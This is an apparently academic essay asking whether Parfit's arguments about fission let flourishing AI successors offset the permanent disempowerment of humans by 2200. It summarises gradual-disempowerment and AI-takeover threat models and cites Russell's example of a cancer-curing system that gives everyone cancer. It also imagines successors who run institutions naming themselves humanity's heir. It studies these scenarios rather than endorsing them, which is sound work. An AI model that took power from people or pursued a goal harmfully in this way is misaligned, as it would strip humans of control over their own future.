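# Splitting into human and AI lineages: whether flourishing AI successors make human disempowerment matter less

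## The question and the ideas it rests on

Suppose that in 2200 several billion humans are alive. They have food, homes and good medicine, but no real say in what happens to their societies. They still vote, but the governments they elect no longer decide much. AI successors flourish alongside them. These artificial minds have inherited humanity's knowledge, carry on many of its projects and hold values that a person today would recognise. Nobody expects the humans to regain their influence.

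Most people would probably call this a great loss for humanity. An argument about personal identity seems to soften that judgement. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, argued that a person who divided into two people, each of whom continued his mental life, would lose nothing that matters in ordinary survival. If something similar holds for humanity, then by 2200 today's humanity has continued in two forms rather than being replaced by strangers. One form is doing very well, so the disempowerment of the other might matter less than it first appears to. Parfit's argument is about persons, and extending it to humanity is an inference from his premises that could fail even if his argument succeeds.

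### Identity, connectedness and survival

Numerical identity is the relation of being one and the same thing. Two copies of a novel can be exactly alike without being numerically identical, but the copy on someone's shelf tonight is numerically identical to the copy they bought last year. Parfit pointed out that identity is one-one, meaning that one thing cannot be identical to two different things. He also pointed out that it is all-or-nothing, so nothing can be 60 per cent identical to something else.

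People readily accept that a question about the identity of a nation or a machine may have no answer. Parfit's example was whether England was the same nation after 1066. The teaching text *What Matters in Survival* gives a similar example, a political party that splits. Its members may say that the old party has ended and two new ones have begun, or that one faction is the old party and the other a breakaway. Once they know who left and what each faction believes, there is no further fact to discover.

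Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between earlier and later mental life. A woman has many such links with herself yesterday if she remembers last night's conversation, does this morning what she resolved to do then, and still has the same short temper. She has far fewer with herself at six. Connectedness therefore comes in degrees, and Parfit (1973) compared it with kinship, where some relatives are closer than others. Psychological continuity is a wider relation that requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Connectedness is strong when there are at least half as many direct links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. At eighty the woman may remember nothing of being six, but if each day of her life was strongly connected to the next, she is continuous with the child.

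Over long periods, psychological continuity can last after connectedness has faded. In his 1971 article, Parfit imagined beings like humans who reproduce by dividing. The first being is as close to its immediate offspring as a person is to himself tomorrow. But memories fade and new ambitions replace fulfilled ones, so after enough divisions no direct links remain. The first being is then about as distant from its descendants as a man is from his great-great-grandson, though an unbroken chain of links between generations still joins them. Parfit suggested that connectedness matters more in survival, but conceded that for actual people this would need more argument than he had given. His suggestion is relevant to AI successors because they might begin close to present humanity and then change much faster than human generations do.

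Relation R is Parfit's name for psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. Because of the causal condition, a stranger who happened to have all of the woman's apparent memories would not be R-related to her if her experiences had played no part in producing them. If the condition required the normal cause, the survival of enough of the brain, it would exclude AI successors. But Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, reports that, on Parfit's view, any cause will do. Philosophers who explain identity in psychological terms generally treat it as Relation R plus uniqueness, which means that only one later person stands in the relation. *What Matters in Survival* abbreviates this to PI = R + U.

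Parfit's claim about branching concerns cases in which R holds between one person and more than one later person. In his main example, surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies, and both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. He cannot be identical with both, since they are two people. But he is related to each of them just as he would be to a sole survivor, and Parfit concluded that this relation contains all that matters in any ordinary case of survival. He compared regarding division as death to regarding a drug that doubles one's years as death, the only difference being that in division the extra years run side by side. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit similarly held that being destroyed by a machine and replaced with an exact replica is "about as good as ordinary survival", although no part of the original brain carries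 over. Parfit (1993) later put the core of the reasoning in two premises, that identity is a one-one relation and that what matters in survival need not be.

Fission is the division of one thing into two later things, each of which continues it. If humanity underwent fission, the human branch would be the biological humans who live on after the split, together with their descendants. The AI branch would be the AI successors who exist alongside them and are strongly connected to present humanity. If humanity can be psychologically connected to successors at all, the links would presumably resemble those within a single life: the successors would draw on the human record as a person draws on memory, carry out plans that humans had made, and keep recognisable traits of human character.

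### How people could lose power, and what kind of power

Disempowerment here means that people across whole societies permanently lose the ability to shape their own future and their society's. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, examines a milder condition called situational disempowerment, which affects individual users and from which they can recover. For example, a user might defer to a chatbot and come away with a distorted picture of reality.

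*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a loss could happen without any AI system setting out to cause it. It argues that economies, states and cultures now give people a fair amount of what they want partly because people have explicit control, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more importantly because these systems cannot run without human work and cooperation. A customer can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she has money, mainly because somebody needs her work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. States also depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, who may refuse an order.

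The mechanism starts when AI systems do this work better or more cheaply. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that do not. Workers no longer receive most of the income, so producers have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are less responsive to their populations because they live on oil or similar revenue. Automated police and armies remove the risk that the security forces will side with the public, which weakens the threat of revolt that has been a check even on autocracies. The obvious fixes tend to move the problem elsewhere. If the state replaces lost wages with a public income, for example, people come to depend on a state that needs them less than before.

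Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, perhaps more than they have now, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The future of 2200 is an example of relative disempowerment.

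Humans can lose influence even if their AI successors share human values, because the mechanism works through competition among firms and states, and it can continue while every AI system does exactly what its instructions require. If the successors cared about the humans and could act together, they could presumably give some of the lost influence back, and the humans would have a stronger complaint against them if they chose not to.

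People disagree about how likely any of this is. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of this type are technologically deterministic, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The criticism has some force, since people interpret new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change their course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies which profit from replacing people will spend part of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion. Neither side can point to a state that has managed without its people's labour, and rentier states are only a partial precedent. The dispute matters much more for forecasting than for deciding how bad the future of 2200 would be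 if it came.

For that purpose it is more useful to know which kind of power people have lost. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) is about AI systems actively seizing power, but its distinctions also apply when people lose power gradually. Domination, the first kind of loss Bales discusses, occurs when someone has illegitimate power over another person. A basketball coach who decides how the players train, with their consent and for their good, has legitimate power and does not disempower them. On one view Bales describes, the ability to control people against their interests is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good day-to-day life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation.

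The people of 2200 are clearly disenfranchised. On the broader view, they are also dominated if the successors could override their interests at will. They need not be incapacitated, since they may still raise families and do work they find meaningful. This combination is easy to underrate because daily life looks much as it should.

Bales also describes a borderline case in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation that gives humans no voice. He counts this as disenfranchisement but leaves it somewhat open whether it is also disempowerment. If disempowerment means losing the ability to shape one's own future and that of one's society, the humans here have kept most of that ability. They govern themselves, and the decisions they cannot influence are mostly about places where they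 do not live. Their situation is closer to one in which both branches flourish than to the future of 2200.

### Five futures to compare

Whether disempowerment matters less depends on the alternatives, so it helps to fix a small set of them.

| Future | Humans | AI successors |
|---|---|---|
| Both branches flourish | Flourish and govern themselves | Flourish |
| Humans flourish without AI successors | Flourish and govern themselves | Never exist |
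| AI successors flourish beside disempowered humans | Live on, but permanently lose their influence | Flourish |
| Only AI successors survive | Die out | Survive and flourish |
| Neither survives | Die out | Do not exist, or die out too |

The table leaves out some possible futures, such as a collapse with scattered human survivors and no successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three extreme endpoints of AI risk: human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. Its definition of permanent disempowerment closely fits the future of 2200, because it allows for people who survive and prosper but have no realistic way of regaining their influence. It defines extinction as the disappearance of all living humans, so the last two rows of the table both count as extinction. Anyone who accepts Parfit's argument and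 applies it to humanity will want to treat those rows very differently, because in one of them something strongly connected to humanity continues.

We also need a baseline case, in which humans are disempowered and have no flourishing successors beside them. All the power might belong to a small human elite, or to AI systems that have nothing in common with humanity and no good lives of their own. If flourishing successors make disempowerment matter less, then the future of 2200 is less bad than this baseline, at least partly because of the successors.

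### Three questions about what matters

"Matters less" can mean at least three things. The survival question is whether humanity keeps what matters in its survival. The value question is how good the whole outcome is, whoever the good belongs to. The claims question is what the people in the human branch can justly complain about. Parfit's argument about division bears directly on the survival question. It does not cover how good life will be in either branch or what one branch owes the other.

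Suppose that in 2200 ten billion humans live in comfort and a hundred billion AI successors have excellent lives. The successors came to run the world through many small steps that no human electorate approved. If Parfit's reasoning carries over, humanity has kept what matters in survival, because the AI branch is strongly connected to it. On the value question, someone who judges outcomes by adding up well-being could rank this future above one in which the same ten billion humans flourish and no successors exist. But a woman in the human branch can object that others settled the shape of her society without asking her. The successors' good lives may outweigh her loss in total well-being, but they do not compensate her if none of the benefit reaches her.

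Small changes to the story change one answer without changing the others. If the hundred billion happy minds had come from another star and had no connection to humanity, total well-being would be the same, but humanity's survival would depend only on the human branch. If the successors were strongly connected to humanity but miserable, humanity would still have continuers in the AI branch, because Relation R holds whether or not life goes well, but the outcome would be dreadful. If the humans had agreed to the transfer of power in a free and informed vote, those who voted for it would have much less to complain of, though the connections and the well-being would be the same.

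The answer to the claims question can also depend on when someone asks it. In a note on a mixed society of humans and AI systems, Bales suggests that human disenfranchisement might be just if the AI systems had moral status and exerted more influence because there were more of them. He adds that it does not follow that people still deciding whether to create such systems should regard this arrangement as desirable. A person living in 2200 might thus have no right to demand that her AI successors give up their votes, but still have a fair complaint against the generation that created those successors.

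Parfit did not keep the questions wholly apart. As Steuwer explains, his claim about what matters was in the first place about prudential concern, a person's concern for his own future. Parfit then drew conclusions for moral theory from it, including that the separateness of persons is less important than many philosophers suppose. Separateness means that each person has only his own life to live, and it is the usual reason for denying that a gain to one person makes up for a loss to another. If Parfit was right to draw these moral conclusions, a favourable answer to the survival question would also weaken the complaints of the human branch. Otherwise, the people of 2200 would keep all their grounds for complaint even if humanity kept everything that matters in survival.

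## Deciding whether a future is a split, an offshoot or a replacement

Parfit's argument bears on humanity's survival only if humanity divides, and in many futures with powerful AI it does not. Humanity could die out and leave successors, or it could continue while something new develops alongside it. Palaeontologists distinguish similar cases in the history of species. *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* (Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways a new species can arise. In bifurcation, the ancestral species ends and two new ones replace it. In budding, one new species arises and the ancestor survives. In anagenesis, the ancestor changes into a single new species without branching. For humanity, these correspond to an even split, an offshoot and a replacement, respectively.

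### Four tests for a split

A split first requires the human and AI lineages to exist at the same time. Some proposals for AI successors deliberately avoid this overlap. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) suggest preparing successors as insurance, to take humanity's place after a catastrophe such as an uncontrollable pandemic or runaway climate change. If the successors start up after the last human has died, humanity has at most one continuer, so this is a replacement. Someone who explains identity as Relation R plus uniqueness, and applies that view to humanity, could even hold that humanity is numerically identical to these successors. But if humans and successors live side by side for two centuries before the humans die out, humanity has split and then lost a branch.

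Each lineage must also be strongly connected to humanity as it was before the split. The time to check is soon after the split, because connectedness fades in any lineage that lasts long enough. The human branch passes almost automatically, since most of the people alive just after the split were alive just before it. The AI branch needs more than human knowledge. A burglar who has memorised a woman's diary knows much of what she remembers, but he does not share her plans or temperament. A familiar type of AI disaster involves the same gap between knowledge and intentions. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a system told to cure cancer gives the whole population cancer to speed up research. Such a system might have read every medical paper and still carry on almost none of the intentions behind them.

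The lineages must then develop separately. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined dividing his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam, working on a problem in two ways at once, and then reuniting it. Few people would say that two candidates sat the exam. If humans and AI systems shared memories and decisions so completely that no plan belonged to one side alone, there would be one much-changed lineage and no separate human branch to lose power. Ordinary trade and conversation do not merge lineages in this way. The separation also need not be perfect. *Speciation and introgression between Mimulus nasutus and Mimulus guttatus* (2013) concerns two species of monkeyflower, one of which budded from the other some 200,000 to 500,000 years ago. Botanists still count them as two species, although genes have crossed between them since.

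Finally, the AI branch must be able to fare well or badly. A future that passed the other tests and failed this one would contain two continuations of humanity, but only the humans would have lives that could go well or badly for them.

### Flourishing without consciousness

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Erler replies to Lavazza and Vilaça, who seem to allow that the AI successors they discuss might continue us psychologically while lacking phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Erler finds this idea strange but coherent. Psychological continuity does not require an unbroken stream of experience, which humans lack anyway because they sleep. If beliefs, desires and memories can be defined by what they do, so that a memory is whatever stores past events and guides later action in the right way, then a system with no experiences could have memories and intentions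 that descend from ours. If such continuity is enough for identity, people could survive as unconscious machines.

A future might even be good for AI successors that are not conscious. Some philosophers count satisfied desires, knowledge, excellence and valuable relationships as good for a person in their own right, and some of these goods do not obviously require experience. If they don't, an unconscious successor that proved great theorems and kept its promises would be doing well. Hedonists would disagree, because they hold that well-being consists of pleasant experience.

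Erler is not persuaded, because he expects that few of us would choose extra years of life spent like a sleepwalker, aware of nothing, even if we could use them to master chess or finish an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. For readers who do not identify with the successors at all, he describes a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each advancing its field with no conscious observer anywhere, and it is hard to see much value in such a world.

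These examples appeal to intuition, and someone who thinks achievement is valuable in itself may resist them. But they show that "flourishing" has two meanings. A vineyard flourishes when it produces a lot of grapes, though this isn't good for the vineyard itself. AI successors could flourish in this sense by multiplying, making discoveries and running a stable civilisation. Their flourishing makes the future of 2200 better in the way the argument requires only if their lives are good for them. If they can't have such lives, and if achievement that nobody experiences has little value, then the disempowered humans are the only ones whose welfare counts, and the successors' accomplishments do almost nothing to offset the humans' loss.

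The sleepwalker case also raises a problem about survival. If Relation R can hold without consciousness, and people have good reason not to want to survive that way, then Relation R cannot be all that matters in survival. A defender of Parfit could reply that the relevant mental states must be conscious, or that a person can keep what matters in survival and still face a future not worth having. Erler's own conclusion is about reasons for action, namely that the case for creating successors would be much stronger if we could assume they were conscious.

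### When the parent survives

Even in a future that passes all four tests, one of the two lineages may plainly be the parent. Biologists disagree about how to treat such cases. Willi Hennig, the German entomologist who founded the classification of organisms by branching descent, held that a stem species ends whenever it splits, even if one branch looks exactly like it. Under this convention, a species begins at one branching and ends at the next, or when it dies out, however much it changes in between (Frozen Evolution, *The cladistic definition of a species*). Humanity would therefore end on the day a suitable AI lineage branched off, even if nobody died and nobody's life changed.

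Many biologists prefer to say that a parent species can survive when a new one branches off. *Climatic niche pre-adaptation facilitated island colonization followed by budding speciation* traces the ivy of Madeira to *Hedera iberica*, which still exists. Some Iberian ivies are more closely related to the Madeiran plants than to other Iberian ivies, but botanists still treat the Iberian species as having continued and the island ivy as a new species.

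The same evidence often fits both a branching that ends the ancestor and one that the ancestor survives. *Future-proofing the Cenozoic macroperforate planktonic foraminifera phylogeny of Aze & others (2011)* recounts that Aze and others used one spreadsheet to draw two versions of a family tree of planktonic foraminifera, which are single-celled sea creatures with shells. In one version every branching ends the ancestor, and in the other an ancestor may persist. The problem also arises for single organisms. *Asexual Organisms, Identity and Vertical Gene Transfer* points out that when an organism reproduces by dividing, there are several ways to understand whether the parent survives.

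Silvestro and colleagues worked out what this choice does to counts of species. Let λ be the rate at which lineages branch, β the probability that a branching is a bifurcation, λₐ the rate of anagenesis, and μ the rate at which species die out without descendants. Then, in the fossil record:

rate at which species appear = λ + βλ + λₐ

rate at which species disappear = μ + βλ + λₐ

Bifurcation and anagenesis add the same amount to both rates, so the net growth in the number of species is λ − μ however the branchings happen. Ten buddings produce ten new species and end none, while ten bifurcations produce twenty and end ten, so there are ten more species in either case. Similarly, two people could agree about every human and every AI successor alive in 2200, yet one might say that humanity ended in an even split and the other that it survived and produced an offshoot.

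Biologists treat the distinction between bifurcation and budding as more than verbal, because it can reflect how the lineages separated. Some expect bifurcation when a barrier cuts a population in two, and budding when a small group becomes isolated at the edge of its parent's range. The choice of label does not add to the losses that individuals have suffered.

When a state breaks up, much can still depend on whether one of the resulting states counts as the old one continuing. Czechoslovakia dissolved at the end of 1992, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia each joined the United Nations as new members. The Czech Republic had about two-thirds of the old federation's people, its capital and, before long, its flag, but it was not the continuing state. When the Soviet Union broke up a year earlier, Russia had only about half of the Soviet population, but it took over the Soviet seat at the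 United Nations, including the permanent place on the Security Council, with the support of most of the other former republics. Serbia and Montenegro also tried to continue Yugoslavia's membership, but other states refused to accept this, and the two joined together as a new member in 2000. The outcomes depended partly on size and resemblance, but also on what each state claimed and what other states would accept.

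If humanity's continuation worked like this, the stronger branch could simply name itself the continuation. The successors of 2200, who run most institutions, might declare that they are humanity and that the biological humans are a minor offshoot. This could have serious legal effects, for instance on property held in humanity's name, but it could not change how strongly either branch was connected to present-day humans or how well anyone's life was going.

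### Which pattern humans and AI fit

AI successors look like an offshoot of humanity if we go by bodies and births. No one is divided in two, and people go on having children while engineers build new minds, largely from human records. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the change is slow enough that most people would notice no break in their own lives. The answer is less clear if we go by culture and institutions. If the AI branch does nearly all the science, runs the courts and carries out most of the long-term plans that people now make, someone who thinks of humanity as a civilisation could regard that branch as its main continuation.

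If the parent description is right and humanity is only the human branch, then humanity as a whole has lost its power in 2200. The successors are not part of humanity, so we cannot count them as a half that kept its power. A mother in prison may be delighted that her daughter is thriving, but her daughter's success does not make the mother partly free.

Parfit could accept all this and still give the same answer about survival, because on his view it makes no difference which branch is identical to the original. The mother's case differs because her daughter does not have first-person memories of her mother's life or carry out her mother's intentions as her own. The argument that flourishing successors make human disempowerment matter less can therefore succeed even if the split is uneven, but only if the successors are connected to humans much more strongly than children are to their parents.

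Offshoots often begin from a small part of the parent population, which gives some reason to doubt that the AI branch would be strongly connected to humanity. The budding monkeyflower descends from one regional group, and its numbers fell as it split off. AI successors might likewise start from a narrow sample of human life, mostly what people wrote down and what firms found profitable to automate. A grandmother's way of calming a frightened child, for example, may never have been recorded. If too much is missing, the AI branch fails the test of strong connection, and humanity in 2200 is disempowered but has a successful descendant.

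### Organisms or minds

Who counts as "us" also depends on what kind of thing each of us is. Sauchelli argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that writers on existential risk seldom settle this before warning about threats to humanity. He compares animalism, the theory that each of us is a human organism, with the psychological approach, the theory that each of us is a mind or self. On the psychological approach, we might in principle outlast our organisms or stop existing before they do.

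If animalism is true, a non-biological AI cannot be one of us, and an AI takeover that ruins the prospects of *Homo sapiens* is an existential catastrophe for us whatever the AI systems are like. Sauchelli notes that this is hard to reconcile with what some writers on existential risk say. Toby Ord counts any new moral agents that humans give rise to as part of humanity, and Hilary Greaves sees no cause for concern in humans evolving into another species. An animalist could accommodate evolution by counting every organism suitably related to *Homo sapiens* as one of us. But suppose environmental damage forced people to gradually replace their bodies with artificial parts, keeping only the upper brain. The amended theory would still classify a successful transformation as extinction, and Sauchelli suspects that many of these writers would not.

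On the psychological approach, whether AI successors could be some of us depends on what minds require. If the conscious states that make us who we are need a biological basis, such as a nervous system, digital successors are again excluded. If functionalism is true, so that a mental state depends on its role and not on its material, AI systems with the right consciousness and psychological continuity could be some of us, perhaps "our exceptionally gifted brethren", and a future in which only they survive might not be our extinction. Sauchelli does not choose between animalism and the psychological approach, but he doubts that present AI systems qualify, because he is not yet convinced that digital systems can have the relevant kind of consciousness. He adds that they could deserve moral consideration without being part of humanity, as many animals do.

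So animalism firmly supports the parent description of the 2200 future, while functionalism supports it very little. But Sauchelli's question is about membership, and he treats "us" as the sum of individual people. Humanity could continue through members of a different kind, just as a family firm can continue under managers from outside the family. Successors that resembled us would not continue humanity without a connection to human history. Animalism also doesn't refute Parfit, since the AI branch could contain what matters without being us.

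### What structure leaves undecided

*A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) examines how far the pattern of descent can identify the right continuer without a theory of human nature. Shkrob represents a history as a series of states joined by modifications, such as fine-tuning or copying an AI model. Each state has a list of characteristics that someone wants to track, such as honesty under pressure. A modification *f* links each characteristic γ to a set of compatible descendants, R_f(γ), which may be empty or contain one or several members. Starting from γ and applying the modifications in order gives a set of descendants at every stage.

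The characteristic is dead along that history if the set is ever empty, and it cannot come back because there is no member left for later ones to descend from. It is preserved if the set has exactly one member at every stage, and diluted if the set is never empty but has more than one member at some stage. A diluted characteristic can be as strong as before. For example, two perfect copies of an honest system would leave its honesty diluted. The status applies to the whole history, so honesty would still count as diluted if one copy later disappeared.

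The scheme is useful for humanity because different characteristics can have different fates. Knowledge of physics would be diluted in 2200, since both branches have it. Growing up in a human body would be preserved, but only in the human branch. Authority over civilisation might also count as preserved, because it has one heir at each stage, even though people lost it to the AI branch. The label does not show who holds the inheritance or whether they should. Shkrob separates possessing a characteristic, being recognised as its heir, and being authorised to hold a status. The successors' control of the courts would show at most that they hold authority, not that they are the truest continuation of humanity.

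His main result on choosing between heirs is that a rule that uses only the structure cannot pick one of two symmetric descendants. It must recognise both or neither. Two descendants are symmetric if we can swap them, relabelling whatever else must change with them, without altering the starting point, the decisions to be made or any relation of descent. For example, x² + 1 does not factor over the real numbers, but over the complex numbers it splits into x − i and x + i. Swapping i and −i preserves all the relevant relations, so nothing in the structure makes one factor the real heir. The same tie is also a problem for closest-continuer views, on which a thing is identical to whichever later thing continues it best.

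Shkrob lists three ways to break such a tie. We can describe the descendants in more detail until a difference appears, bring in a rule from outside, or change what is being decided. Palaeontologists' models of budding use an outside rule to label the branches. At each branching, *The fossilized birth-death model for the analysis of stratigraphic range data* (2017) labels one branch A, for the continuing ancestor, and the other D, for the new descendant.

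Humans and AI successors are not symmetrical in any reasonably detailed description, because they differ in their bodies, their origins and how fast they change. The result therefore allows a structural rule to prefer one of them, but it gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who counts biological descent will choose the humans, while someone who counts the completion of human projects may choose the AI branch. Shkrob stresses that a more detailed description can break a symmetry without justifying the resulting preference, and the same holds for differences that were there all along.

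Often there is no need to choose between the branches. The tie is a problem only if we insist on exactly one heir, and Shkrob treats that requirement as a separate, normative premise. Parfit's argument doesn't need it, because what matters in survival can hold between humanity and both branches. A single heir is needed for things that two branches cannot both have in full, such as the final say over how the Earth is governed.

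## Testing whether branching is as good as ordinary survival

Humanity can keep what matters in two branches only if a relation to two successors can be worth about as much as the same relation to one. Parfit supports this mainly with the imagined brain operation described earlier, which he named My Division. Critics have attacked most steps of his argument.

### From half a brain to two people

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) started with two easier cases. In the first, a man's body is dying but his brain is healthy, while his identical twin has a dying brain in a healthy body. Surgeons move the man's brain into his twin's body. Parfit thought it clear that the man survives, because getting a whole new body is only the extreme case of getting a new heart or new lungs. The second case is that of real people who lost the use of one hemisphere of the brain through a stroke or injury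 and lived on, although they may have had to relearn things such as adult speech. Together the cases suggest that the man would survive if surgeons transplanted half of his brain and destroyed the other half.

In My Division, the surgeons transplant half of the man's brain into the body of each of his identical triplet brothers, Jack and Bill, who have fatal brain injuries. Parfit assumed that either half of the brain could do everything alone. He admitted that surgeons would probably never be able to divide the lower brain without impairing it, but he considered this a technical obstacle. Dividing one stream of consciousness into two might have been impossible in principle, but he believed that this had already happened to patients whose hemispheres surgeons had disconnected.

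Parfit considered four answers to what happens to the man. One is that he does not survive. But he would have survived if either transplant had been the only one, so Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Two more are that he survives only in Jack's body or only in Bill's. The halves are exactly alike, so it is hard to see what could make him one of these people and not the other. A believer in Cartesian egos, indivisible subjects of experience that exist separately from brains and bodies, could say that the man's ego ended up in Jack's body. Nobody could check this, since the person in Bill's body would be just as sure that he was the original.

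The last answer is that the man survives as both. Parfit thought two versions of this answer were not incoherent but distorted the concept of a person too much. In the first, the operation leaves one person with two bodies and a divided mind. If the two lived at opposite ends of the Earth, then met years later and played tennis without recognising each other, we would have to say that one person was playing against himself. In the second, the two people together make up the original man, as the Pope's three crowns make up one crown. If they fought a duel, we would have to ask whether three people were fighting, and whether a fatal shot was a murder, a suicide or both.

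Parfit's solution was that the four answers do not describe four different possible outcomes. Once we know that two people will wake up, each with half of the man's brain and each continuous with him, we know everything, just as we do when a political party splits. Parfit thought the best description is that the man is neither of the resulting people. He explained in *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (1993) that this is a proposal for tidying up our concept of a person, not a claim to have discovered a further fact about the man.

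Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters, and that losing one's identity in this way is about as good as ordinary survival. If identity were what mattered, the man should regard the operation as nearly as bad as death, since nobody afterwards will be him. But his relation to the person in Jack's body lacks nothing, because it is exactly what it would have been if the surgeons had destroyed the other half, and in that case he would have survived.

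He allowed that division could be slightly worse or slightly better than ordinary survival. If the man's greatest wish was to write a certain book, both of the resulting people would want to write it, and it would be pointless for both to do so. The woman he loves might love them both, but she could not give each her undivided attention. On the other hand, a man who longed to be both a novelist and a philosopher could divide, and each resulting person could take up one career and be glad of the other's success.

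### The independence premise

This argument depends mainly on what we can call the independence premise, that the man's relation to one of the resulting people cannot lose its worth merely because the other exists. In the formula PI = R + U, the premise concerns the value of Relation R when U, uniqueness, fails. Parfit listed four possibilities: R without uniqueness might have no value, less value than before, the same value, or more. He argued that uniqueness can make only a small difference because it does not affect the relation's intrinsic nature, or what the relation is like in itself, which he thought must be what matters most.

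In one of his examples of the premise, surgeons have put half of the man's brain into Jack's body, and the other half is in a different wing of the hospital. If somebody drops the other half, only one person wakes up, and he is the original man. But if the second transplant also works, the original man wakes up in neither body. Anyone who thinks identity is what matters must therefore believe that an accident in another wing would save the man's life.

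Parfit was responding to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who had set two requirements for a criterion of identity. Whether a future person is me must depend only on the relation between us, and must not depend on a trivial fact. Parfit argued that no plausible criterion meets both. But he could meet close counterparts of them by asking whether the relation contains what matters, rather than whether the future person is me.

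Independence does not hold for value in general. Finding a second copy of a rare stamp lowers the price of the first, and an investor's secret tip is worth less to her once her neighbours know it. The premise is plausible for survival because people do not usually want to survive in the way a collector wants a rare stamp. A man who hopes to wake up after an operation wants to see his children again and get on with his work, and he rarely hopes that nobody else will do the same. Some of his hopes may depend on his being the only one, as in Parfit's examples of the book and the beloved. Disappointing those hopes makes the resulting lives somewhat worse but takes nothing out of the relation. The premise is compatible with such losses, and it leaves open whether two such relations are worth twice as much as one.

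### A gamble on two operations

Speaks (2018), in *Personal identity and division*, a handout for a philosophy course, uses a gamble to test the claim that identity is what matters. After a terrible accident, surgeons can save a patient only by transplanting half of her brain into a new body. Each half has a 0.6 chance of success, and she can ask them to try one half or both. If the two operations succeed or fail independently, trying both has these possible results:

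| Successful transplants | Chance | Is anyone afterwards identical to the patient? | Does anyone continue her mental life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | No | No |
| One | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 | Yes | Yes, one person |
| Two | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | No | Yes, two people |

She should choose a single operation if she cares about identity, because it gives her a 0.6 chance of exactly one success, compared with 0.48 if she chooses both. If she cares about having at least one continuer, she should choose both, which raises her chance from 0.6 to 0.84. Speaks thinks it obvious that she should choose both, and he suggests imagining the same choice for a loved one. Caring about identity also leads to stranger advice as the surgeons improve. With a success rate of 0.4, she should ask for both operations, because 0.48 is better than 0.4. With a success rate of 0.9, she should ask them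 not to attempt the second, because it would cut her chance of exactly one success from 0.9 to 0.18.

The gamble is good evidence that branching is not as bad as death, but weaker evidence that it is as good as ordinary survival. Let death be worth 0, ordinary survival 1 and branching *v*. Two operations are then worth 0.48 + 0.36*v*, which is more than the 0.6 that one operation is worth whenever *v* is greater than one third. So a patient who chooses both may still think that branching is much worse than ordinary survival. A success rate of 0.9 is a harder test, because she should then choose both only if *v* is greater than eight ninths. The second operation would reduce her risk of complete failure from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but it would bring an 81 per cent chance of dividing. Someone who disliked the idea of having a double could reasonably hesitate.

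### Attempts to keep identity important

The philosopher David Lewis denied that division ends anyone's existence. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, explains Lewis's view with a case in which someone uploads her mind to two computers. Lewis regarded a person as a series of stages spread out over time. Two such series can share some of their stages, as two bus routes can share a street. On this view, there were two people all along, who shared every stage until the upload, and both survived it. We can therefore go on believing that identity matters.

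One drawback of the view is that any number of people may be sharing your body now, ready to separate later. Parfit also objected that there can still be continuity without identity. If one of the computers breaks down soon after the upload, one of the two people stops existing, although somebody continuous with her earlier life carries on in the other computer. That gives her the continuity she may have wanted, but not her own continued existence, and Lewis conceded the point. Still, he and Parfit agreed that a person who is about to divide evenly has no reason to dread it, though they disagreed about whether she keeps her identity.

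In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick argues that the closest continuer of a thing counts as the original, provided that it is close enough. Identity therefore depends partly on whether there are rival continuers. Nozick illustrated this with an imagined history of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who fled the Nazis. A few exiles who kept meeting in Istanbul might count as the Circle if nobody else had carried on, but not if a larger group was meeting in America. The theory fits the way people talk about clubs and institutions, and it gives its supporters a reason to reject Williams's first requirement.

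In My Division, the two resulting people tie, so neither of them is the original man. The tie explains why identity fails, but it gives him no reason to mind. If anything, it helps Parfit, because the more identity depends on distant rivals, the harder it is to believe that a person's deepest interests depend on identity. The exiles in Istanbul would lose a title when the news from America arrived, but their meetings could go on as before.

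Another way to resist Parfit is to deny that the man has definitely lost his identity. The draft paper *Parfit on Division* argues that our present rules leave it indeterminate whether he survives, and that we need not adopt a new rule on which he dies. In one of its examples, Gunther cares about a particular geranium because his mother left it to him. Somebody then divides it into two plants with equally good claims to be the original. Gunther does not regard this as a disaster, perhaps because neither plant has clearly failed to be his mother's. His reaction does not show that he never really cared whether a plant was hers.

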